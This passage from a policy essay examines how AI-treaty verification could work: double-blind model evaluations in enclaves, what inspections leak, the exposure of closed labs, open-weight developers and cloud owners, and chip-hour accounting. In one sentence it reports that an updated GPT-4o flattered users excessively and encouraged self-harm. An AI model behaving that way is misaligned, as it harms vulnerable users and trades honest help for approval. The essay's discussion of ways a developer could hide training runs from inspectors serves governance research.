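Both sides could see the code, and the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. The enclave was meant to hide the weights and the questions, but these were already public. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way. It did not show that the method protects anything valuable, that it can conceal an architecture, or that it works on the large clusters that leading models need. It also did not try to link the tested weights to a model in service, which a treaty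 would depend on.

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that the pilot ran on private data and that its approach could work at scale today. But OpenMined, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, describes both assets as public and says the pilot missed its central milestone, which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential.

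*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind had its own Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tested in August 2026. Google DeepMind put the model into an enclave in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with prompts of its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

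This was a much better test of secrecy, but it relied heavily on trust in Google. Some of the model's software was proprietary and the evaluators could not inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude against them, but Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. It also ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them. The stakes were also fairly low, since the model was small enough to run on a single H100 and rivals would have wanted its weights far less than those of Google's best model.

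A treaty verifier from a rival state could hardly accept such an arrangement. Because today's enclaves might not withstand a hostile state, Harack suggests checking the most sensitive work in a neutral data centre, much like the mutually trusted cluster. That would give the verifier more assurance, but the laboratory would have to bring its weights to a building that its rival had helped to set up, whereas in the Google pilot the weights never left Google's own cloud. Closed laboratories may therefore be least willing to join the kind of check that a foreign government is most likely to believe.

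### What leaks around a sealed test

Encryption hides the contents of a transmission but not its length. If a developer streams its weights into an enclave, anyone watching the connection can count the bytes and estimate the model's size, unless the developer pads the file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. When many enclaves work together, the timing of their messages could also reveal how the model works. The 2024 pilot left this problem for later research.

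The verifier also learns a little from the hashes. A new hash means the developer has changed its model, and two products with the same hash must run on the same weights.

Checks of training size can leak more. Fist and colleagues cite early evidence that readings of a data centre's power use, chip activity and temperature may reveal what kind of work it is doing, unless the operator disguises it. An observer could distinguish initial training from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards, and both from serving customers. A rival with months of readings could work out how a laboratory divides its computing power, which is part of its strategy.

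A declaration could also reveal a laboratory's training schedule. If a laboratory declares that 100,000 chips will train one model for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival would know roughly how large the next model is and when its training would end, and could time its own launch accordingly.

Some leaks depend on how much the enclave releases. If it releases only a score, the examiner learns little beyond what the treaty requires. But in the Google pilot, AVERI's staff read the model's answers to judge them, and an examiner who did this with an unreleased model would learn a good deal about its abilities. A rival could also use a large enough collection of answers to help train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

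### Why these laboratories may be the most exposed

A closed laboratory's income depends directly on its secrets. Whoever obtains the weights and has enough chips can offer the same service without paying for the training. The laboratory cannot take the weights back, and it may not find out that someone has them. In the formula for exposure, V is high, and k is close to zero as long as the weights have stayed secret.

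Secrecy also leaves verifiers few alternatives to going inside the laboratory. Evaluators can download an open-weight model, but Harack writes that developers of closed models generally let them only put questions to a model and read its replies. Some outsiders get access to weights for especially important tests, but Trask, Messing and colleagues find that most evaluators struggle to obtain a copy. These researchers know of no case in which an outside evaluator received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. Almost all the evidence about a closed laboratory's training therefore has to come from the laboratory itself.

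Fist and colleagues warn of a trade-off between making a data centre fully verifiable and securing it against the most capable states, because some verification devices give hackers and disloyal employees more ways in. They add that no commercial AI data centre is close to that level of security today. They think well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights, so p is above zero even before inspections begin. A laboratory might reasonably worry that its rival would use the inspections to find out where to break in.

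However, a model's weights lose much of their commercial value within a year if rivals can match the model in that time. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the American frontier. A domestic competitor would also find it hard to sell a stolen model openly. The argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models and recent discoveries, and for inspectors who answer to a state with laboratories of its own.

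### Whether the danger is overstated

Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical worries about greater openness are manageable. They believe most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, such as how abilities grow with computing power or how much each stage of training contributes. If so, k is close to 1 for such information, and revealing it in a check would do little harm. They offer no evidence of what each company knows, but their claim is plausible because the companies are all working on the same problems.

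The argument that rivals already know the information does not extend to the most valuable items in the table. Fist and colleagues call the weights "the crown jewels", accept that some information about new breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication, and want the technical disclosures to remain voluntary. On how far individual companies have automated their research, they argue only that the public interest outweighs the commercial sensitivity. So it may be harmless to reveal roughly how much computing power the industry uses for reinforcement learning, but a rival would still like to know that a particular laboratory doubled its share last month.

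Another reason for doubt is that laboratories already give outsiders access. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic reports daily contact with British and American government testers during critical phases in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

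In September 2026 Dario Amodei went further and promised outside evaluators desks and badges at Anthropic, access to its training and safety procedures, and the right to publish their main findings without its editorial control. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the plan within hours. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but they set no date for the auditors to finish.

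These arrangements show that a closed laboratory can tolerate admitting outsiders, but they are all voluntary, and a company can withdraw from them. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had launched its model Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute, the first time a laboratory had withheld a major model from it (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A laboratory that picks its own evaluator can choose one with no reason to pass secrets to a rival, which lowers both p and V. Under a bilateral treaty, it might have to admit people who work for the rival's government.

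The existing access also covers only some of the companies' secrets. Pre-launch tests include unreleased models, but only ones the company is about to sell, and a research prototype may never reach that stage. Amodei's evaluators might learn more about the training recipe than most testers do, depending on how much of the procedures they see. Neither they nor an auditor would need a copy of the weights to do what the companies have announced.

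The laboratories' own support for verification tools is harder to interpret. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as companies after its publication. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The wording Nolan quotes calls for "technical and governance tools" but does not mention inspections.

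The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would require each laboratory to be able to verify that the others had stopped. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. These positions are compatible because a company with a great deal to lose has good reason to want verification tools that reveal only whether it has complied. Anthropic's support for developing such tools therefore does not show that it would accept the checks available now.

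## Open-weight developers: what publication settles and what stays secret

A company that publishes its weights has released what a closed laboratory guards most closely. Anyone can download them (k = 1 in the formula for exposure), so letting an inspector see them does no further harm. That might make open-weight developers the easiest to verify, if a verifier can learn what it needs from the weights.

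### The case for starting with open models

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models suit cooperation between the United States and China because researchers in either country can download a model and check it against an agreed standard. Neither side has to trust the other or build special facilities. They add that both governments want open models to succeed and would probably face a public backlash if a powerful one caused a serious incident.

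Some of this checking already happens. Loke and Casper note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has been testing DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and that a Chinese think tank with government ties has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Testers do not have to negotiate access when the weights are public.

Loke and Casper propose starting with a joint working group of experts, which could later agree on shared standards. Their argument supports treaty verification only if the weights are public, the rule concerns properties that the weights reveal, and the published model is the one that matters.

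Because the weights of an open-weight model are public, examiners can test it without most of the arrangements that a closed laboratory would need. Examiners can hash the downloaded file to record which model they tested. They can run the test on their own computers, so the weights need no sealed enclave and the developer never sees the questions. The developer hosts no visitors and interrupts no work, so the burden of access and disruption is close to zero.

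Published weights are most useful for checking compliance with rules on dangerous abilities, although examiners need a harder test than for a closed model. Anyone can retrain published weights, so it is not enough that the model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapts a risk framework for closed models to open ones. It calls for developers to attack their own models before release, by retraining and editing them, to find out what a skilled misuser could extract. It cites research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated state-of-the-art methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. An ordinary test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a misuser could get the model to do. Outsiders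 who have the weights can also run the harder test, which they can seldom do with a closed model.

Weights reveal much less about the size of a training run. A common estimate for language models is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens it processed in training. An outsider can count N in the downloaded file but has to rely on the developer for D. For a model that uses all of its 100 billion weights for every token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while training on 20 trillion would take 1.2 × 10²⁵. The file would be the same size in both cases. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs.

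The weights also reveal little about how the developer worked. A treaty might require developers to remove dangerous material from their training data, which Tse and colleagues consider one of the most durable protections for an open model. A verifier could test the model for knowledge of that material, but finding it would not prove that the developer broke the rule. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study that found one version of such filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. The verifier would have to look at the training data to tell whether the filter had failed or had never been applied.

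A treaty could also require a company to follow its own safety procedures. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta released Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Anyone can download Llama 4, but the weights do not show whether Meta assessed it privately.

### Models that nobody can download

The weakest premise is that the published model is the one that matters. Inspecting OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma reveals very little about GPT-6 or Gemini. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on one index of ability at the start of September 2026 were closed, and the next four were open. Mozilla also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Loke and Casper themselves accept that open models lag by a few months. A rule about the most capable models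 would therefore apply mainly to models that outsiders cannot download.

Even open-weight models are secret before their release. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it opened access in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through Z.AI's own service, and the full weights came last. Until it published the weights, Z.AI had the same reasons as a closed laboratory to protect them. A cap on training runs and a rule on a company's internal use of its models would both apply during this period, so an inspector checking compliance could leak the weights while they were still secret and valuable.

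The published file also does not show what a company runs on its own servers, because the company can publish one version of a model and sell access to another. If the treaty covers the service, the verifier needs the same random server checks as for a closed developer.

Loke and Casper's argument is therefore convincing for their own proposal to develop shared standards for published models. It does not apply to a treaty that limits training or covers anything a company has not released.

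### The data, the recipe and the chips

Özcan and colleagues observe that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI systems to come with information about their training data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none met this requirement.

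*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) provides a more detailed count. It checks the documents that accompanied 41 models or groups of models against 24 requirements for disclosure about the initial training. ChatGPT made a provisional assessment, and both researchers then verified every item. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.2 requirements on average and at most 10. The other 14, which also came with substantial access to training code and data, averaged 16.1. Part of this gap arises because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to sort the models and to score them.

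For 23 of the 27 open-weight entries, the developer disclosed how much training data it used, so an outsider can often estimate the size of the run, but only by trusting the developer's figure. Developers adequately explained how they acquired the data in only five cases. None of them gave a sufficient breakdown by subject, released the training code or provided what an outsider would need to reproduce the data.

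OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, belongs to the more open group. Its three entries met 15, 17 and 17 of the requirements. Because the data and code are public, outsiders can search the training text for forbidden material. If the developer also publishes saved states from training, outsiders can re-run parts of the training on their own machines, without a mutually trusted cluster to protect the inputs.

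| What the verifier wants to know | From weights alone | From weights, data, code and saved states |
|---|---|---|
| What the published model can do | Yes, including after retraining | Yes, including after retraining |
| Size of its training run | Only with the developer's token count | Largely, by re-running samples |
| Whether the developer filtered the data | Only indirectly | Yes, if the published data are complete |
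| Which chips did the work | No | No |
| What else those chips did | No | No |
| Unreleased models | No | No |

Even OLMo's developers leave some gaps. Islam and Zaman gave OLMo 3 no credit for three items that OLMo 2 had disclosed adequately: the computing used in the final training, the company that provided it, and the other models on which OLMo depends. A report could contain relevant numbers and still miss the full requirement, so the lost credit doesn't show that the developers withdrew the earlier documents or hid the figures. But even an entirely open project could run a second, secret model on the same chips without its published files showing it, so a treaty that limits computing would still need someone to account for the chips.

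Some open-weight developers have become more secretive about training. DeepSeek's successive releases scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3, while Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6 and then recovered to 8. A commercial motive is plausible, though the scores do not establish one. A company that publishes each model's weights cannot stay ahead by keeping them secret, so its advantage depends more on the training recipe for its next model. An inspector with access to that recipe could threaten the company almost as much as an inspector with access to the weights would threaten a closed laboratory.

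### Whether open-weight companies disclose more

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, suggests that most influential open-weight companies do not publish most of what a verifier would ask about. Inspections would expose little if they did. The index scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. Five had published that model's weights.

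Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41. Among the open-weight developers, IBM (95) and the Israeli company AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek (32), Meta and Alibaba (26) averaged 30. The four closed companies in the middle of the ranking, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged about 40.

The results by topic show where publishing the weights makes a difference. Each figure is the percentage of indicators that the company satisfied:

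| Company and model | Weights | How it acquired data | What the data contain | Computing | The model itself | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 92 | 0 | 22 | 75 | 60 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 17 | 20 | 44 | 75 | 20 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 33 | 20 | 22 | 75 | 20 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 17 | 20 | 11 | 75 | 0 |
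| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 58 | 40 | 100 | 75 | 40 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 33 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The open-weight companies did best on facts about the model itself, such as size and architecture, many of which anyone could work out from the weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned one point out of five on the contents of the data, for stating how much they used. All three disclosed less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI did.

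The most relevant indicator for a cap on training runs is how much computing the final run used. Only IBM and Writer disclosed this adequately. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, keeps its model closed but disclosed more on this point than DeepSeek, Meta or Alibaba.

The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better, while Wan, Klyman and colleagues compiled the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba from public information. The index dates from December 2025, and all these companies have since released newer models. Results are better under a less demanding standard. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, includes a documentation score based on the EU's AI Act. Models from OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families scored 31 out of 42.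 The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, whose Swiss developers designed it with the Act in mind.

IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than its rivals do. But IBM had less at stake, since it estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only $10 million. It reported that $2 million of this went to the final run of initial training, so a verifier who looked only at that run would have seen a fifth of the spending. Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about computing for the models believed to have used the most computing, which a treaty would probably target.

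### What published weights give away about training

Publication can reveal things that the developer meant to keep secret. Models memorise some of their training text, and researchers can recover parts of it.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of particular books open-weight models have memorised. The researchers divided books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave a model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was at least one half for passages covering 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book. This threshold is demanding, because a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average. The largest models they tested had not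 memorised most of the books.

Public weights make it easy to calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from a book, because anyone can run the model and see the probability it gives to every token. A company that sells access can withhold those probabilities and block answers that reproduce a book. Publishing weights therefore creates a legal risk even without an inspection. Copyright lawsuits can be expensive even for large companies. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit brought by authors.

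In the formula, outsiders' ability to recover a text from the model raises k, so an inspector who finds the same text in Meta's files reveals less than before. Publishing the weights does not remove this part of exposure, though, because the inspector would also see the many books that the model did not memorise. A complete file in the training folder would also be better evidence than passages recovered from the model, since parts of a famous book can reach a model through quotations on other websites.

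Researchers can also test whether one model descends from another, using a method that Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test relies on the arbitrary order of the artificial neurons within a layer. Shuffling the neurons along with their connections doesn't change how the model behaves, so two models that started from separate random weights would have similar neurons in the same positions only by chance, while a retrained copy usually keeps its parent's order.

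The test measures how similar two models are, then shuffles one of them many times, measuring again each time. If the original pair is more similar than all 999 shuffled pairs, the chance of that result for unrelated models is at most 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a version that works when someone has tried to disguise the relationship, although Tse and colleagues caution that methods for tracing a model's origins can be defeated with some effort.

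A verifier could use this to find out whether a developer trained a supposedly new model from scratch or retrained an old one, which affects how much computing the developer must account for. The finding could also embarrass a developer that had hidden the model's origin. Developers outside China face this risk too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

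However, the test cannot settle how much Chinese models owe to distillation, which is the most contentious question about their origin. A distilled model can start from its own random weights and learn only from another model's answers, in which case it has no inherited order of neurons for the test to find. Evidence of distillation is more likely to be in the training data.

### How a check of data or chips could hurt a compliant developer

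In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but allege that these companies used proxies to evade restrictions and broke the American companies' terms of use. Z.AI also co-wrote the risk framework for open models.

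China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

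The two governments had already discussed the issue in private. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes July talks in Chengdu where American officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitment.

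Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These findings are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they do not establish the advisory's stronger claim that it is the core of these companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

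Suppose DeepSeek joined a treaty that limits only the size of training runs, and kept to the limit. The verifier would need some of the training data to confirm this by re-execution. If the sample contained answers from Claude or GPT, DeepSeek would pass the treaty's test but give its accusers evidence of distillation. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. The companies could sue, and the US government could use the finding to justify new restrictions. These legal consequences, L in the formula, would fall on a developer that had obeyed the treaty.

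The finding might do limited damage if US officials already believe it, but proof from DeepSeek's own files would be much harder to dismiss as groundless. A cluster that both sides trust would reduce the risk, but the Chinese side would still have to believe that inspectors could not search the data for anything else.

Chip counts raise a similar problem, even though they reveal few technical secrets. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and, according to AsiaOne, announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If inspectors recorded the identity of every chip in a Chinese data centre, American investigators might trace some of them back to a smuggler.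 The developer could lose its supplier, and the people who arranged the sale could face prosecution.

These risks depend more on a developer's country and suppliers than on whether it publishes its weights. An American open-weight company has little to fear from a chip count, but a data check might expose it to copyright claims. A closed Chinese developer would have the same trouble with restricted chips as DeepSeek. Publishing weights does not reduce the risk from a chip count, because the weights contain no record of the hardware.

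### Rules that nobody can keep after release

Some proposed rules would require a developer to control its model after launch. Scher and Thiergart explain that to check how people use a model, a verifier must know about every running copy and confirm that each has the agreed oversight. They think the most promising method is to keep the weights inside a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. They estimated in 2024 that this would take one to five years to develop.

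Publishing the weights makes this impossible from the day of release. It also removes other controls, according to Tse and colleagues. The framework for closed models that they started from relies on checking users' identities, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where it runs. All of these require users to reach the model through the developer. Once people run their own copies, the developer cannot see what they do or make them install a correction.

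Closed and open-weight models differ most clearly in whether their developers can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw the copies that others already had. If a treaty required developers to withdraw any model that failed a later test, OpenAI could easily comply for GPT-4o but would be unable to for gpt-oss-120b.

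Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Hosting platforms can remove a model, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the original do not reliably carry over to modified versions that users upload. Researchers have also proposed putting identifying marks in the weights, but these can be removed with some effort. Another proposal is to encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware can unlock them, but nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model.

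In practice, a rule that requires lasting control over deployment bans open release of every model it covers, even if its text never mentions open models. A developer that has published its weights cannot comply, however willing it is and whatever access it gives. Checking for a violation would be trivial, since anyone can see that the weights are on the internet. The developer's loss comes from the rule rather than the check, so it is not part of verification exposure.

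A rule could instead apply before publication, while the developer still has a choice. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. Models with broadly acceptable risks can go straight to full release, those with tolerable risks go first to selected researchers or are offered only through the developer's own service, and those with unacceptable risks stay unpublished. Because developers cannot reverse a release, Tse and colleagues want open models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. A verifier could check whether a model meets that threshold, but it would have to do so while the weights were still secret, with the same precautions as for a closed laboratory.

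Gomes prefers to leave the weights open and move the oversight to the chips that run them. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar scheme, in which nearly all AI chips would have controls and run only approved models. They estimate that this would take two to six years and think it probably infeasible for any model that runs on consumer hardware. Gomes acknowledges that people already run compressed open models on ordinary computers. The largest models still need a lot of computing power to run, as Tse and colleagues point out, so chip-level oversight could cover their heaviest users. The chips' owners, most of whom had no part in training the model, would then have to admit the verifier.

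## Data-centre owners: other people's secrets

Most of what an inspector could see in a hyperscaler's data centre belongs to its customers. The same building may be training a start-up's model, screening molecules for a drug company and processing a hospital's patient records. None of these customers agreed to the treaty, and some may be in countries that never signed it.

This complicates the formula for exposure, which counts only the inspected party's own losses. Suppose a leak costs the drug company $100 million, but its contract limits the cloud company's liability to $5 million. The cloud company's exposure then includes the $5 million and any business it loses, while the drug company bears most of the harm. An owner could therefore accept inspections that its customers would refuse. A fair comparison requires estimating the customers' exposure separately.

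The owner also has its own secrets, including how many chips it has and how it arranges them, which a chip count reveals. Usage records show how much capacity is spare, which would help a competitor set prices or a large customer bargain for a discount. A foreign government could also estimate how much computing power the country could redirect in a crisis.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Verifiers would touch customers' secrets mainly because of compute accounting, a form of bookkeeping that tries to explain everything the chips did. Its unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. For a data centre with 100,000 chips over 90 days, it works like this:

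1. Add up all the chip-hours: 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million.
2. Subtract the hours that the verifier has confirmed as permitted work. If that is 95 per cent, it subtracts 205.2 million.
3. Ask whether the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours could hide a forbidden run.

A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that peak, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the owner's unverified chip-hours could have supplied about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the treaty's limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the owner has not shown that it complied, although it may have done nothing wrong. It would have to get the unverified total below 6.9 million chip-hours, which means verifying about 96.8 per cent of all its chip-hours. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, verifying 68 per cent would be enough.

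The first step is fairly easy. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the total with electricity meters on the units that power the servers, along with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The second step is much harder, because the verifier has to work out how many hours a job should have taken. One of their methods uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = verified operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed share of the peak)

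The verifier has to assume jobs ran efficiently. Otherwise a cheat could finish a declared job early and use the spare hours for something else. But this assumption penalises honest customers whose software is slow. If a customer used 1 million chip-hours at 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed and the verifier assumes 50 per cent, the declared job accounts for only 600,000 of those hours, and the other 400,000 look suspicious.

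Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. A closed laboratory that spends months tuning one training run should get close to the utilisation the verifier assumes. Many of a cloud company's thousands of customers won't, so the same formula would probably leave the company with more unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help provers run their jobs more efficiently, but in a rented data centre it would be the customers who needed that help.

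The formula also depends on the chip's peak speed, which creates a problem for hyperscalers that design their own chips. If an owner understated the peak by a fifth, every job would seem to need a quarter more chip-hours. In the example, this would free about 41 million chip-hours for secret work. The verifier could compare the chip with a known one or, for a more precise check, take it apart layer by layer and scan it. Baker and colleagues propose these checks because a chip vendor might collude with the prover. When the owner designed the chip, the vendor and the prover are the same company, and a scan could reveal a design it sells to no one.

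If the remainder is still too large, the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand a pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. A pause at a laboratory delays the laboratory's own work, but at a cloud company it could also take down the hospital's service.

### Why unrelated customers get drawn in

Compute accounting adds up all unexplained chip-hours, regardless of who used them. Suppose a bank, a film studio and a weather service together use 6 per cent of the chip-hours and refuse to disclose what they ran. That leaves 13 million chip-hours unexplained, enough to hide a forbidden run even if the verifier has checked every AI developer in the data centre. Military customers might be unable to cooperate.

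The verifier can't ignore small customers, because a developer could rent chips under several names or in several places. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, which spreads one run over separate sites, could let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run. In the example, 5,000 chips running for the whole 90 days would use exactly the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours.

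Much of this work may have nothing to do with AI, since AI chips can also run simulations and other heavy calculations. Baker and colleagues outline several ways to deal with it:

- The customer moves the job to ordinary processors, which the treaty does not cover.
- The customer does the task with a neural network instead, so that the verifier can check it as AI work.
- The verifier develops a test for that kind of job, similar to re-execution.
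- The verifier confirms that the job is not AI by examining its code, the way data move between the chips, or the design of the cluster.
- If the job is not sensitive, the verifier just looks at it.

These options affect customers differently. A weather service that publishes its forecasting code loses almost nothing by showing it. A bank's code might reveal how it trades, so the bank would probably prefer to move the job to ordinary processors, even if it took longer. Recognising a job by its data movements would let the bank keep its code private, but a cheat might disguise a training run as a simulation. Baker and colleagues describe these options only briefly and do not test them.

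### What each method reveals about customers

The methods for checking a data centre differ greatly in how much they reveal about the people who rent it:

| Method | About customers | About the owner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Almost nothing, unless a customer has its own marked area | Number and type of chips, layout | What the chips did |
| Power sensors | When jobs run, and perhaps what kind they are | Use of the chips, spare capacity | How much computing took place |
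| Network taps | All traffic passes through the tap, but only hashes leave | Volume of traffic | Work whose results never cross a tapped cable |
| Limits on data flow | Nothing about the content of jobs | Wiring | Training that fits inside one group of chips |

With power sensors, the owner can protect customers by measuring less finely. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre, and these would combine all the customers' power use. Measuring each chip would be more accurate, but it could require changes to thousands of servers and would make it easier to follow a single customer's jobs. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example, an error of 2 per cent would be 4.3 million chip-hours, more than half of what a forbidden run needs.

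The readings could stay in the data centre. IAEA inspectors read their devices' logs on site while the facility's owner supervises, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they record nothing else.

Limiting the flow of data between groups of chips protects customers' secrets best, because nobody has to read any code or traffic. If each group had a link that carried one megabyte per second, it could send 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. But if the groups were training a trillion-weight model together, each might have to send a two-terabyte update, which would take 23 days. Loading a new model of that size would take just as long, so the owner would need a supervised way to bring models in.

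This method would also stop customers from training legal models across several groups, so the owner would have to set aside part of the building for such work and verify it in some other way. Scher and Thiergart expect progress in distributed training to make verification harder. If a cheat finds a way to train with much smaller or less frequent updates, a slow link will no longer prevent it.

### A design for rivals who do not trust each other

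*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how taps and re-execution could work in a building that several customers share. For a model that is answering users' questions, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The owner isolates a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the verifier taps the cables that connect it to the outside. The taps see every customer's traffic, as well as file transfers and the logins of technical staff.
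2. The taps send out only hashes, through a fibre splitter that lets the owner confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The owner keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of which hashes belong to which job.
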